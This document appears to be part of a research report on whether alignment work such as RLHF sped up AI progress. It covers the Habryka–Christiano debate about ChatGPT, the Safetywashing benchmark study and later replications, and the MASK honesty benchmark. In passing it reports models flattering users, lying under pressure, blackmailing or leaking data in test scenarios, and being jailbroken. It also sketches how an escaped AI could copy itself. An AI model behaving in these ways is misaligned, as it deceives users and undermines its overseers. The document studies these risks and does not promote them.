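Just after ChatGPT's success, Habryka could not understand how anyone could call RLHF unimportant to revenue. In his first comment, he called RLHF the only substantial difference between ChatGPT and GPT-3. He had argued for two years that RLHF was removing an obstacle to selling language models. He thought the biggest problem with earlier chatbots had been stopping them from saying controversial things, and that RLHF gave developers much finer control over this. ChatGPT then started a race between Google and Microsoft and raised OpenAI's valuation. Habryka estimated that the combined effect was equivalent to about $10 billion of investment in AI capabilities. When UBS estimated that ChatGPT had reached 100 million monthly users within two months, he raised his earlier estimate of its impact by half.

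Christiano credited ChatGPT's success mostly to factors other than RLHF. OpenAI had trained it to talk directly with the public, while its earlier models were for software developers, and had made it much easier to use. The underlying model was also better, and the product surprised people because they had not noticed how much language models had improved since GPT-3. He thought the effect would have been very similar if OpenAI had used supervised learning, training the model to imitate examples of good conversations. Another commenter agreed that the excitement came mainly from a free and convenient chat window.

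Two of OpenAI's models offered a partial test of RLHF's effect. OpenAI had trained text-davinci-002 with supervised learning and text-davinci-003, released a few days before ChatGPT, with RLHF. Christiano had seen comparisons that suggested a real but modest difference between them. One commenter, who had worked with OpenAI's models most days for a year, noticed a big improvement from the original GPT-3 to text-davinci-002 and a less clear one after that. Another had got unimpressive results from small Turing tests on text-davinci-002, but found ChatGPT much better at dialogue on the day it came out.

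These impressions prove little, partly because the models differed in more than one way. Commenters pointed out that text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003 both started from GPT-3.5, so the big improvement after GPT-3 came with a new underlying model as well as new training. The two later models also both relied on human feedback. According to OpenAI's documentation, as one commenter summarized it, text-davinci-002 was trained to imitate the model outputs that human reviewers had rated highest, so it used human ratings even without a reward model. A modest gap between the two therefore shows that one way of using human feedback worked about as well as another, which is a weaker claim than Christiano needed.

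### Microsoft's chatbot as a test

One commenter suggested that RLHF and supervised training might differ only modestly in how well they produce good responses and more in how well they prevent bad ones, which may matter most to companies deciding whether to release a product. In February 2023 Microsoft added a chatbot to its search engine, Bing. The chatbot, known by its internal name, Sydney, became notorious for hostile and erratic replies. Habryka saw this as new evidence. Gwern Branwen, a writer on AI, had guessed that Microsoft had not used RLHF, and Habryka inferred that Sydney was what a few months of work with the next best method could achieve. He called the result economically unviable and offered to bet that if Microsoft tried to fix it with more supervised training and no RLHF, it would still fail far worse than ChatGPT.

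Others in the thread doubted that Sydney was a fair example. One thought Microsoft had trained it badly, since it repeated itself a great deal, while text-davinci-002 and Google's early LaMDA did not, even without RLHF. Another pointed out that Sydney searched the web and that users were planting text online to steer it, a problem ChatGPT did not have. The same commenter partly supported Habryka, arguing that average scores on ordinary tasks are a poor guide to what happens when thousands of people try to make a product misbehave. Microsoft announced in March that Bing had been running on an early version of GPT-4, so the two chatbots did not share an underlying model. Because the chatbots differed in so many ways, and the crucial difference was a guess, Sydney's behavior could not show that supervised training was inadequate.

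Better evidence came from John Schulman, who led the team that built ChatGPT. On the Dwarkesh Podcast in 2024, Dwarkesh Patel asked him whether anybody could have made ChatGPT with OpenAI's paid fine-tuning service, which trained its models further on chosen examples. Schulman thought that someone with access to GPT-3.5 could have come "pretty close" through several rounds in which people edited the model's own outputs, though it would not have been easy. He thought one round of training on text written by people would not have been enough, because a model has trouble matching examples that it could not have produced itself.

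Schulman's answer partly supports each side. He agreed with Christiano that reinforcement learning was not essential, but thought the simplest version of Christiano's alternative, supervised training on a collection of good conversations, would probably have fallen short. Schulman thought a method in which people repeatedly correct a model could work, though he remarked that it looks a bit more like reinforcement learning. Anyone who objected to RLHF because it made chatbots marketable would have had the same objection to this method. Schulman also recalled that OpenAI had released another model trained with reinforcement learning shortly before ChatGPT. He thought it would have been decently close to ChatGPT if it had been given a chat window, though it was worse at getting facts right and at knowing its own limits. That fits Christiano's emphasis on the interface. Schulman was the person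 best placed to know, but this is his recollection and no experiment backs it up.

The interview is also relevant to Christiano's expectation that this kind of training would matter more over time. Patel noted that the then-current GPT-4 had an Elo score about 100 points above the original's. That lead means people preferred the newer model's responses about 64% of the time. Schulman attributed most of the gain to post-training, the stage that includes RLHF, and compared its effect to that of more computing power. He cited better data, more data, and repeated rounds of releasing a model and learning from its use, so RLHF accounts for only part of the gain.

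### From $10 billion to weeks

Christiano at first found Habryka's $10 billion figure absurd, partly because he thought it referred to investment in OpenAI, when Habryka meant the whole industry. Habryka guessed that total investment in AI in 2023 was between $200 billion and $500 billion, with about $100 billion going to new companies and the rest spent inside firms like Google and Microsoft. He thought the total could easily swing by 50% from one year to another, and that about half of the swing depended on which products succeeded. That half would be $50 billion to $125 billion, so ChatGPT's $10 billion would be 8% to 20% of it, which he thought reasonable for the most successful AI product so far.

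One commenter thought the total was too high. If four big companies each invested $50 billion, and every $300,000 salary came with twice as much spending on equipment, each company would be paying for about 55,000 people. The commenter guessed that the major companies would invest about $50 billion combined. That lower total would not necessarily help Christiano's case, because $10 billion would be a larger share of it.

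Christiano had also objected that Habryka's reasoning assigned too much influence to too many causes. OpenAI's existence, Google's decisions, GPT-3, GPT-4 and better chips all affected investment, and he did not see how each could be worth so much without the causes adding up to far more than the total. A commenter answered that such effects can exceed the total. If neither of two founders would have started a company alone, each of them is responsible for the whole company. Christiano himself later supplied a second correction, which concerns how uncertain quantities combine. If independent causes each push investment up or down by a typical amount *s*, then *n* of them together push it by

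$$\sqrt{n \times s^2} = s\sqrt{n}$$

If a hundred causes each have a typical effect of $10 billion, their typical combined effect is only $100 billion, because many of the effects cancel out. Many influences could therefore be as large as the one Habryka described.

After he and Habryka cleared up the misunderstanding, Christiano said he was probably happy to agree that ChatGPT had raised investment by $10 billion out of $200–500 billion, or 2–5%. He guessed that an increase of that size would bring forward artificial general intelligence (AGI, or AI that can do most of what people can do) by one to two weeks, or by less than one week if it lasted only a year. A crude check gives similar numbers. If progress were proportional to spending, 2–5% more money for a year would buy about 1–2.5 extra weeks of progress, and diminishing returns would reduce that. Overall, Christiano estimated that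 AGI would have arrived one to four weeks later if OpenAI had not released ChatGPT, while Habryka estimated 8–16 weeks.

| | Christiano | Habryka |
|---|---|---|
| Main cause of ChatGPT's success | Chat format, easy access and public surprise | RLHF, for at least half of the effect |
| Extra investment | 2–5%, on a broad count of the total | 2–5% |
| Effect of this money on AGI compared with other AI spending | No special weight | 3 to 5 times as much |
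| Chance of a much larger race | Not counted separately | Small, but it raises the average |
| Effect of the release on timelines | 1–4 weeks | 8–16 weeks |

The biggest difference between Christiano's and Habryka's estimates is how directly they assume the money aims at AGI. Most AI spending goes to things like recommending videos or improving advertisements, while the money that followed ChatGPT went disproportionately to companies trying to build general systems. Habryka had previously guessed that a dollar spent on AI applications speeds up AGI only a tenth as much as a dollar spent on AGI research. For the mixture that ChatGPT attracted, he used a multiplier of three to five, with what he called huge uncertainty. Multiplying Christiano's one to four weeks by three to five gives 3–20 weeks, a range that contains Habryka's whole estimate, so this difference alone could explain their disagreement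 about timelines even if they agreed on the amount of money.

Habryka added that new investment may attract further investment, and that there was a small chance ChatGPT had drastically changed the race between companies. Both effects are harder to quantify. Because his figure is an average over possible outcomes, an unlikely but large effect can change it a lot. For instance, a 5% chance of losing a year and a half adds about four weeks. Christiano did not explicitly deny that such a chance existed, and nothing in the thread suggests how either of them could have measured it.

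Both estimates are for ChatGPT as a whole, not for RLHF alone. Habryka credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's impact, which on his numbers would be at least 4–8 weeks. Christiano's total was smaller, and he attributed a smaller share of it to RLHF. He was willing to call ChatGPT's release a "really destructive decision". He could do so without regretting the research, because OpenAI could have developed RLHF without releasing a free chatbot.

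### More companies in the race

Habryka worried most that more companies would now try to build AGI, an effect that measuring the speedup in weeks does not capture. He considered Google and Microsoft less careful than the leading AI labs of the time, and thought governments would find it harder to regulate AI with both of them competing. A commenter suggested the opposite, because very large companies often welcome rules that they can afford to follow and smaller rivals cannot. The same commenter thought a sudden wave of impressive products might also make the public more willing to support regulation.

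Christiano wrote in the thread that the extra entrants probably mattered more than the timelines themselves. In an October 2023 interview on the Dwarkesh Podcast, he said competition makes it very hard for anyone to switch off an AI system that has started to misbehave, because rivals will keep theirs running. It also gives developers a reason to deploy systems they know they do not understand, since somebody more reckless might do it first. He concluded that most of the harm ultimately comes from many people being able to develop AI. If that is right, counting weeks understates the harm from indirect spillover, possibly by a lot on his reasoning.

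### Whether others would have done it

Christiano's low estimates depend heavily on replaceability. He asked how many dollars of investment ChatGPT had moved forward in time, and how far. He thought public opinion would have caught up with the technology eventually, probably when OpenAI released GPT-4. GPT-4 came out 15 weeks after ChatGPT, so on this view ChatGPT moved the excitement forward by about 15 weeks. The argument works better for the ChatGPT release than for RLHF, because OpenAI used RLHF on GPT-4 too.

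Christiano was confident that somebody would have developed RLHF anyway. Schulman's team specialized in reinforcement learning, and Schulman confirmed in his interview that it had turned to language models after GPT-3. Habryka was unconvinced, because Schulman also cared about safety and might have dropped the project if someone had convinced him that it removed an obstacle to selling AI. Christiano doubted that Schulman would have dropped it, because he thought Schulman wanted to make useful things. Habryka wanted to see a lab with no ties to this group develop RLHF independently. The only other lab he knew of that had developed it before ChatGPT was Anthropic, whose staff had largely come from OpenAI. He also pointed to the long gap between GPT-3 and ChatGPT, which he put at a year and a half, though it was about two and a half years.

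Sparrow, a chatbot that Google's DeepMind trained with RLHF and described in September 2022, complicates Habryka's claim without refuting it. The method had reached DeepMind through Irving, who had worked on it at OpenAI for safety reasons and was one of the senior researchers on Sparrow. This fits Habryka's account better than Christiano's, though a few years is too short a time to show that no one else would have tried RLHF.

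Defending a research project as replaceable raises a further difficulty. A commenter argued that if others would have developed RLHF anyway, Christiano's work achieved nothing, and if they would not have, it did harm by advancing capabilities. Christiano replied that most work in science and engineering matters only because it gets something done sooner or in a different way. That reply is sound, but it applies to harms as well as benefits. A team that brings RLHF forward by a year gives alignment researchers a year's head start and may give companies one too. Christiano argues that his team worked on RLHF before it had much commercial value, so researchers got a longer head start than companies did. His admission about GPT-3 weakens this argument, because the researchers' head start produced less than he had hoped.

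The replaceability argument also justifies one researcher's work on RLHF better than it justifies a whole field's. A researcher who declines to work on RLHF can expect a colleague to take over. But if everyone who cares about safety follows the strict spillover rule, those colleagues decline too, and the work has to wait for people with other motives. As Schulman's case shows, much can depend on who would have followed the rule. Christiano counted him as a replacement, while Habryka counted him as someone the rule might have stopped.

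In the same thread, Christiano said that the big argument for a negative impact concerned the role of safety-minded people in training language models at all. That role is hard to separate from RLHF. Dario Amodei, who was Christiano's manager at OpenAI and later co-founded Anthropic, has recalled that the whole reason for scaling the models up was that smaller ones were not smart enough for RLHF. Another co-founder added that the safety team also wanted to forecast AI trends. If Amodei's recollection is accurate, part of the speed-up from larger language models is also due to RLHF, and none of the estimates for ChatGPT include that part.

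### Delay and the later jump

Christiano also argued that avoiding RLHF would have done little good even if it had slowed AI down. He thought people would have underestimated language models for longer and invested less in them, creating an "overhang" of unused potential, and then hurried once they realized their mistake. He would much rather see transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society, arrive when a training run costs $10 billion than when one costs $1 billion, because at the higher price companies would have less room to leap ahead by quickly spending ten times as much.

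He also thinks a week of safety research is worth more when dangerous systems are near, because he expects most of the effective work to happen once researchers have models that exhibit deception and exploit flaws in their rewards. Few people were working to reduce the risk in 2018, so he did not think it did much harm to bring a ChatGPT-like awakening forward by a week. He expected these effects to cancel most of the benefit of slowing down. He compared holding back RLHF to opposing a simpler tax code so that taxes stay painful and voters resist new ones. That might work for someone who wants lower taxes, but it is a poor way to reduce the damage taxes do.

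A commenter replied that it would be better if people collectively decided not to rush afterwards either, but didn't say how to bring that about. The commenter also doubted that safety work gets easier as AI advances, because an AI that generates and checks research ideas is just as useful to reckless people, and because more advanced systems deserve less trust. This second objection is more damaging, since Christiano's argument depends on late safety work being much more valuable than early work.

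How much of a delay a later rush could make up depends on what was delayed. Public opinion can catch up quickly, as it did with ChatGPT, but data centers and chip factories take years to build. A company that orders them a year late will probably not make up the whole year, however much it spends. ChatGPT's popularity led companies to order them sooner, so the overhang argument seems weakest for the spending that the $10 billion estimate is about.

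In his October 2023 interview, Christiano described a related danger that does not depend on investors. If people agree to deploy AI slowly because they think it is unsafe, a system that escaped their control would have no reason to keep to the agreement. It could copy itself or use military equipment in ways that people had refused to allow. The more capable AI becomes during the restraint, the greater the advantage of a system that ignores it. The argument suggests that pausing deployment is risky if capabilities keep growing, but it gives little reason to develop RLHF early, because it concerns restraint in using AI that already exists.

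### What better data could add

Habryka and Christiano agreed that ChatGPT had shortened timelines, and even Christiano guessed that his own work had shortened them by a few days. By either man's estimate, a strict rule that counts any indirect spillover would have forbidden RLHF. But ChatGPT was the most commercially successful AI product of its time. Habryka himself said that a few such effects tend to be far larger than the rest, so picking the single biggest one is likely to turn up an extreme. Most alignment projects probably shorten timelines by far less than a week, and these estimates don't show whether many small projects add up to more.

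Some of the disagreement could be tested. A company could train one copy of a model with several rounds of human editing and another with RLHF, let the public try to break both, and see which, if any, the company would be willing to sell. Records from Google and other labs could show whether anyone without ties to OpenAI's safety researchers was planning something similar in 2022. Monthly budgets could show how much spending followed ChatGPT and where it went.

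The multiplier of three to five is hard to check because it describes how much more a dollar given to an AI lab in 2023 speeds up a system that nobody had built than a dollar spent on something else. The chance of a drastic change in the race between companies is equally hard to check, because we can observe only one outcome and either would be compatible with a 5% probability. Those two assumptions account for most of the difference between the estimates of 1–4 weeks and 8–16 weeks.

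## Safety benchmarks that rise with general ability

Test scores give evidence on whether safety and capability rise together in AI models. This is a narrower question than how far ChatGPT sped up AI, but the evidence is firmer because it doesn't depend on guesses about investors. A benchmark is a standard set of questions or tasks with a rule for scoring the results, and researchers have built many for honesty, fairness, moral judgment and other safety properties. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) compared such benchmarks with tests of general ability across dozens of openly available language models. It found that around half of the safety benchmarks tracked general ability closely.

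A company could therefore train a larger model, watch its safety scores go up and announce progress on safety. The term for this, safetywashing, predates the study. Scholl (2022) proposed it in a LessWrong post, *Safetywashing*, by analogy with greenwashing, in which a company makes itself look kinder to the environment than it is. He expected more people to exaggerate the safety value of their projects as the field attracted money. One of his examples was a new company that planned to train models to use every software interface in the world and called this the "safest path to general intelligence".

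A commenter on *Beware safety washing*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, objected that anyone can look up a company's carbon emissions, but nobody knows what the correct approach to safety is. Ren and colleagues get around part of this problem by using the word more narrowly, for presenting gains in capability as gains in safety. People can check that without agreeing on what safety requires. (A later paper, *Safety Washing*, uses the phrase for something else, the tendency of current tests to overestimate how safe models are.)

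### How the method works

Ren and colleagues began with 26 chat models, which developers had trained to follow instructions or hold conversations, and 12 capability benchmarks covering knowledge, common sense, mathematics and reading. They put the scores in a matrix *B*, with a row for each model and a column for each benchmark, and rescaled every column to have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. They then applied principal component analysis, a technique that finds the direction in which a set of data varies most. The result, the first principal component or *PC*₁, is a list of weights, one for each benchmark. A model's capability score is the weighted sum of its rescaled results:

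$$\text{capability score}_i = (B \cdot PC_1)_i$$

This score accounted for 70.8% of the variation in the chat models' results and 78.3% of the variation among 27 base models, which had received only their first round of training. The scores have no absolute meaning, but they rank the models sensibly. Mixtral 8x22B, the best chat model in the study, scored 4.85, and the tiny Qwen-1.5 0.5B scored −7.56.

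In the last step, the researchers ranked the models by capability score, ranked them again by their results on a safety benchmark, and calculated how well the two rankings agreed. They used Spearman's rank correlation:

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{n(n^2-1)}$$

Here *n* is the number of models and *d* is the difference between a model's places in the two rankings. Identical rankings give 100%, opposite rankings give −100%, and unrelated rankings give a value near zero. Ren and colleagues reversed some scores so that a higher number always meant a safer model.

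The example below shows the whole calculation, using invented scores for five models on two capability benchmarks and two safety benchmarks. "Candor" is the share of cases in which a model refuses to agree with a mistaken user.

| Model | Knowledge | Mathematics | Capability score | Truthfulness | Candor |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | 10 | −2.0 | 30 | 70 |
| B | 50 | 20 | −1.0 | 45 | 75 |
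| C | 60 | 50 | 1.0 | 55 | 50 |
| D | 70 | 30 | 0.5 | 60 | 55 |
| E | 80 | 40 | 1.5 | 75 | 60 |

Model C's knowledge score is average, so it becomes 0 after rescaling. Its mathematics score is 20 points above average, and the standard deviation is 14.1, so it becomes 20 / 14.1, or 1.41. With two benchmarks that rise together, the first principal component gives each a weight of 0.71, so C's capability score is 0.71 × 0 + 0.71 × 1.41, or 1.0. From least to most capable, the models are A, B, D, C, E. Ranking them by truthfulness swaps only C and D, so the squared rank differences add up to 2 and the correlation is 90%. For candor they add up to 32, and the correlation is −60%. In this made-up case, a company could raise its truthfulness score by building a more capable model, but its candor score would probably fall.

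Ren and colleagues found that their capability benchmarks correlated with one another at 67.5% on average. For comparison, they note that scores on the math sections of the SAT and the ACT, two American college entrance tests, correlate at 81.5%. A safety benchmark that correlates with capabilities about that strongly is hard to tell apart from another capability benchmark. The researchers called a correlation below 40% low.

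Because the method uses only ranks, it ignores how far apart the scores are. If model E had scored 61 on truthfulness instead of 75, the correlation would still be 90%. A diagram in the paper therefore adds a second condition, so that a benchmark lends itself to safetywashing when both its correlation and its "slope" are high. *The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research* (adamk, Ren and colleagues, 2024) summarized the study on LessWrong, where nostalgebraist commented that the paper never defined "slope". He thought reporting how much scores vary between models would be clearer, because nobody will advertise a tiny improvement however closely it tracks capability. One of the researchers largely agreed. The published results are mostly correlations, so they show whether a safety score rises with capability but usually not how much.

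### Which scores rose

The table gives the main results for chat models. The last column shows the correlation with the computing power used in training, which the researchers knew or could estimate for 21 of the 26 models.

| Benchmark | Content | Correlation with capability | Correlation with training compute |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Questions about long passages | 88.8% | 91.6% |
| ETHICS | Moral judgments about everyday situations | 82.2% | 81.6% |
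| TruthfulQA | Questions about popular misconceptions, multiple choice | 81.2% | 83.1% |
| MT-Bench | Conversations graded by a language model | 78.7% | 79.8% |
| GPQA | Graduate-level science questions | 77.7% | 77.2% |
| Chatbot Arena | Public votes between two anonymous models | 62.1% | 61.5% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Power-seeking and harm in text adventure games | −49.9% | −31.6% |
| Sycophancy | Repeating the answer a user seems to want | −66.8% | −66.8% |

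Ren and colleagues class MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena as alignment benchmarks. Under the definitions used in this report, they measure usefulness, because they record which responses people like, or which ones a language model predicts people would like. It is therefore unsurprising that more capable models score higher on them. This weakens the case for presenting a rise in these scores as a safety result, but it doesn't show that trying to do what users intend is the same as being able to do it.

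The study includes QuALITY and GPQA because researchers use them for experiments on scalable oversight. Ren and colleagues argue that many oversight methods are really ways of getting better answers, and cite Math-Shepherd, an automated version of step-by-step scoring, as a sign that the field has drifted toward mathematics scores. That may be true, but the correlations are weak evidence for it. GPQA's creators made the questions difficult so that researchers could study how people get reliable answers from a system that knows more than they do. Such an experiment tests whether the person ends up with the right answer, while the correlation with general ability covers only how well the model does alone.

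Resistance to three kinds of jailbreak, prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, had a mildly negative correlation with capability, between −28.4% and −42.8%. The strongest negative correlations, from −81.1% to −87.5%, came from a test of knowledge useful for making biological and chemical weapons or for cyberattacks, where the researchers counted wrong answers as safer. So a developer who simply builds a more capable model should expect it to score better on ETHICS and TruthfulQA but also to know more about weapons.

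### The choice of metric

Calibration is a model's ability to judge how likely it is to be right. If a perfectly calibrated model is 70% confident in each of a thousand answers, about 700 of them will be correct. Ren and colleagues compared models' calibration on MMLU, a broad test of academic knowledge, with their accuracy on the same test. Calibration correlated with accuracy at 95.5% when measured by the Brier score, but at 20.1% when measured by root mean square (RMS) calibration error. For image classifiers, the correlations were 98.5% with the Brier score and 15.2% with RMS error.

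The two numbers differ because the Brier score has two parts:

$$\text{Brier score} = \underbrace{E\big[(p_c - c)^2\big]}_{\text{calibration error}} + \underbrace{E\big[p_c(1-p_c)\big]}_{\text{refinement}}$$

Here *c* is the model's confidence and *p_c* is the share of answers at that confidence that are correct. RMS calibration error is the square root of the first term. The second term shrinks as a model becomes very accurate, whatever its confidence.

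Suppose one model is right 60% of the time and always 60% confident. It is perfectly calibrated, with a calibration error of 0, but its refinement term is 0.6 × 0.4, or 0.24. Another model is right 95% of the time and always 85% confident. Its confidence is ten percentage points too low, which adds 0.01, but its refinement term is only 0.0475. Despite its worse calibration, the second model has the better Brier score, about 0.06 against 0.24 (lower is better). A developer could truthfully report the better score and present it as progress in calibration when the model had only become more accurate.

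The Brier score works much better for comparing calibration techniques on a single model, where accuracy changes little. Ren and colleagues still advise against it, because researchers tend to ignore rules about how to use a benchmark. They describe how early work on image recognition in bad conditions, such as blur or noise, adjusted its scores for general ability, and later work dropped the adjustment. The developers of Google's Gemma models likewise reported results on part of a bias test, BBQ, as a safety metric. BBQ included that part only as a comparison, and scores on it have a 76.8% correlation with capability.

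RMS error isn't fully independent of ability either. On PIQA, a test of common sense about physical objects, its correlation with accuracy among chat models was 47.9%, above the study's limit for a low correlation. TruthfulQA's correlation with capability also depends on the scoring rule. It is 81.2% for the multiple-choice version. When models write their own answers, a weak model can avoid falsehoods by giving uninformative ones, and the correlation is 32.8% for the share of answers that are true. It is 72.9% for the share that are both true and informative.

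### Knowing and tending

Scores on ETHICS rose with capability, while scores on MACHIAVELLI and the sycophancy test fell. Ren and colleagues suggest this is because ETHICS tests whether a model can recognize what is right, which is a kind of knowledge. MACHIAVELLI and the sycophancy test measure propensities, the ways a model tends to behave. A model could know that flattery is dishonest and still flatter its users.

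This is close to the distinction between capability and alignment that this report's definitions rely on. Ren and colleagues warn against ever relying on such distinctions without testing them, and their own data give reasons for caution about predicting from a benchmark's description whether it measures ability. One part of ETHICS, about duties and reasonable excuses, tests knowledge as much as the rest does, but its correlation with capability was only 38.8% among chat models. Benchmarks for robustness to hostile inputs also differ widely. ANLI, a set of questions written to fool the language models of its time, had a correlation of 81.5%, while resistance to GCG, an automated jailbreaking method, had a correlation of −28.4%. Both fall under "adversarial robustness", and people defend both with much the same arguments.

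The correlations also depend on how developers trained the models. Resistance to jailbreaks written by people correlated with capability at −79.2% among base models, so more capable ones tended to be easier to misuse. The correlation was −31.4% among chat models, apparently because developers' further training had removed much of the link between ability and compliance with harmful requests. For ambiguous questions in BBQ, the correlation with capability was 30.8% among base models and −37.3% among chat models.

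adamk and colleagues expect correlations to change as models improve. They recall that truthfulness seemed less tied to scale among weaker models, and predict that avoiding sycophancy will also come to rise with capability. The evidence so far is thin. *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026) reports a small rise in sycophancy among models released since 2024, too small to distinguish from chance. *FIGS* (2026) found that eight recent models, including GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.1, failed between 26% and 64% of its sycophancy tests. Neither result is a correlation with capability, but they give no sign that scale has started to solve the problem.

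### Tests on newer models

Ren and colleagues excluded closed models from their main analysis, mostly for technical reasons, and the best open model at the time was well behind GPT-4o. Later studies with stronger models and different methods support some of the study's findings better than others.

The idea of a single capability score holds up well. *One Capability or Many?* (2026) found that the first principal component accounted for 79.4% of the variation in scores among frontier models. Epoch AI's *Benchmark correlations*, from a research group that tracks AI progress, gives a median rank correlation of 0.73 across 17 benchmarks. Two technical problems affect how much weight such numbers can bear:

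- Epoch AI's *Benchmark scores are well correlated* warns that comparing models released years apart raises correlations, since newer models are better at almost everything. Ren and colleagues' models came out within about a year of one another but ranged from half a billion to 180 billion parameters, which probably has a similar effect.
- *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) criticizes principal component analysis for absorbing errors that belong to particular benchmarks, such as a model's trouble with an unusual answer format, into the estimate of capability.

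Desai, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *What AI Benchmarks Actually Measure*, come closest to repeating Ren and colleagues' study. They ran 53 open and closed models on 56 benchmarks, 39 of them for safety, and analyzed the 48 that gave usable results. Benchmarks for ethics, bias, privacy and unsafe behavior correlated more strongly with capability than with one another, both for models released before October 2024 and for those released after. This supports Ren and colleagues on ethics, but the two studies seem to disagree on bias, since Ren and colleagues found low correlations with capability for most bias tests. Both findings can be true because the studies partly measure different things. A bias benchmark may correlate weakly with capability and even more weakly with other bias benchmarks.

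In a regression on pairs of benchmarks, Desai and colleagues also found that a shared format, such as multiple choice, predicted similar rankings about twice as strongly as a shared concept, such as bias or reasoning. Most of Ren and colleagues' capability benchmarks are multiple choice, and so is the version of TruthfulQA with the highest correlation, 81.2%. Some of that correlation may therefore reflect skill at multiple-choice tests, but this can't explain all of it, because the figure for true and informative written answers is nearly as high.

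Agent benchmarks, which test models that use tools and take actions, give less clear results. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (Wang, Han and colleagues, 2026) tested up to 22 models released in 2024 and 2025. One of the benchmarks, R-Judge, has a model label records of an agent's actions as safe or unsafe. Models' scores on its official metric had a 0.76 correlation with their MMLU scores, but the share of safe records they labeled correctly had a correlation of only 0.16. On the official metric, a program that always answered "unsafe" would have beaten five of the 21 models with valid results.

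Wang and colleagues also show that such correlations can easily mislead when there are few models. With seven models, the correlation between safety on R-Judge and safety on another benchmark was −0.64, which suggested a trade-off. With 18 models, it was 0.02. A quarter of random groups of seven drawn from the 18 gave a correlation of at least 0.5, positive or negative. Ren and colleagues had 26 chat models, which is better but still not many, so a correlation of 30% or 40% in their results could easily be somewhat different with another selection of models.

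Wang and colleagues also found that models with similar scores on knowledge tests differed in safety depending on who built them. After they adjusted for knowledge, the developer still accounted for roughly a third of the variation in how often models blackmailed people or leaked information in fictional scenarios, and for more than half of the variation in resistance to jailbreaks. The study included only a few models from each developer, and the researchers do not claim to have shown a cause, but the differences suggest that capability alone does not determine a model's safety. *PropensityBench* (2025), which measures how inclined models are to use dangerous abilities, found a similar contrast. Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet both ranked high with users, but Gemini was among the most inclined to misbehave and Claude among the least.

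*Item Response Theory for AI Safety* (2026) analyzed eight safety benchmarks on 134 models and found that they measure three separate traits. How strictly a model refused harmful requests was almost unrelated to its score on TruthfulQA. A high score may also reflect safeguards outside the model. In *AIR-BENCH Live* (2026), GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8 received perfect scores because filters on their developers' servers blocked every harmful prompt before it reached the models.

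### Two directions of influence

Ren and colleagues' results suggest that many safety scores rise as a result of developers making models more capable. They did not study whether improving a model's alignment makes it more capable or useful, so their results don't support the claim that alignment research speeds up AI. Someone who thinks alignment work cannot avoid making AI more useful would need evidence of that effect.

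A correlation between TruthfulQA scores and general ability doesn't show which one causes the other. The figures for training compute help, because developers choose how much compute to use before anyone can test the finished model, so a good TruthfulQA score cannot have caused a large training run. It is much more likely that large training runs produce good scores, perhaps partly because companies with big budgets can also afford more safety work. But these figures don't show whether making a particular model more truthful would also make it more capable, since larger training runs could improve both without either one affecting the other.

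A benchmark can track capability closely across models even when a particular technique raises the benchmark without raising capability. In InstructGPT, RLHF greatly improved GPT-3's results on TruthfulQA, while most of its scores on standard ability tests stayed level or fell. Similarly, *FIGS* reduced sycophancy in all eight models just by adding an instruction to put accuracy first, which left their underlying abilities unchanged. The instruction also made most of the models colder toward users.

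Work on a safety property can also make models more commercially useful when its benchmark correlates only weakly with capability. RMS calibration error has little to do with accuracy, but a customer who uses a model for legal research would gladly pay for one that signals when it is likely to be wrong. A technique for improving calibration could then bring in revenue and speed up the next model. To judge this spillover, researchers have to apply a technique to a fixed model and measure the model's safety, capability and appeal to customers before and after. Ren and colleagues made a similar comparison for calibration and found that chat models had an RMS error 11.5% higher on average than base models. The training that made the models pleasant to talk to also made them worse at estimating their own reliability.

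The study is also a poor guide to how much alignment research overlaps with capabilities work. It covers benchmarks that researchers try to improve on, and leaves out interpretability, the detection of hidden backdoors and other areas without well-established tests. Even among the benchmarks it covers, about half did not closely track capability. Benchmarks can also miss the property they are supposed to measure. For example, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) tested accuracy and honesty separately in *The MASK Benchmark* and found that larger models were more accurate but not more honest.

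The results do bear on replaceability. If a property improves whenever companies scale up their models, a safety researcher who works on it is mostly speeding up something that would have happened anyway. adamk and colleagues therefore advise safety researchers to leave such properties to people who work on capabilities, and to concentrate on problems that persist or get worse with scale. That advice would steer researchers away from some work with high spillover, but its purpose is to avoid wasted effort, which can conflict with avoiding spillover. The same post describes the ideal training technique as one that ties as many safety properties as possible to capability, so that every later model becomes safer as it becomes stronger. A developer with such a technique would have one less reason to hesitate before building a bigger model, so a supporter of the strict spillover rule would have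 to oppose the technique.

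## Honesty, accuracy and flattery

Step 2 of the argument holds that customers pay for models that tell the truth. This looks like the safest part of the step, since hardly anyone wants an assistant that makes things up. But people use the word "honest" for at least three properties, and customers value them differently:

- **Truthfulness** means that a model's statements match the world.
- **Honesty** means that its statements match what it believes.
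- **Calibration** means that its stated confidence matches how often it is right.

Suppose a user asks three models for the capital of Turkey, which is Ankara, though many people would say Istanbul. Calibration can only be judged over many answers, so assume that each model is right 60% of the time on questions like this one.

| Model | Belief | Answer | Truthful? | Honest? | Calibrated? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
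| A | Istanbul | "Istanbul. I'm about 60% sure." | No | Yes | Yes |
| B | Istanbul | "You're right, it's Ankara." | Yes | No | No confidence stated |
| C | Ankara | "Ankara. I'm certain." | Yes | Yes | No |

Model B got the correct answer by agreeing with its user, who may be wrong next time. A grader who checks answers only against the facts would mark model B right and model A wrong, even though model A accurately reported its belief and its doubts.

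### Lying under pressure

To measure honesty, researchers first have to find out what a model believes. In the MASK benchmark, Ren and colleagues treat a belief as the answer that a model gives consistently when nothing is pushing it to lie. They leave open whether models believe things in the way that people do. The test works as follows:

1. The researchers start with a proposition whose truth they know, such as "The US poverty rate in 2020 was above 5%". (It was 11.4%.)
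2. They give the model a pressure prompt, written by a person, that creates a reason to say something false about the proposition.
3. They ask the model about the same proposition three times without pressure. For yes-or-no propositions, they add two indirect questions to check that the belief is consistent.
4. A second language model works out which answer each response commits to, and a program compares them. If the statement made under pressure contradicts the belief, it counts as a lie.

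The benchmark does not count an answer as a lie if it is evasive or if the model has no consistent belief. It also covers only false statements, so a model can mislead people by leaving something out and still pass.

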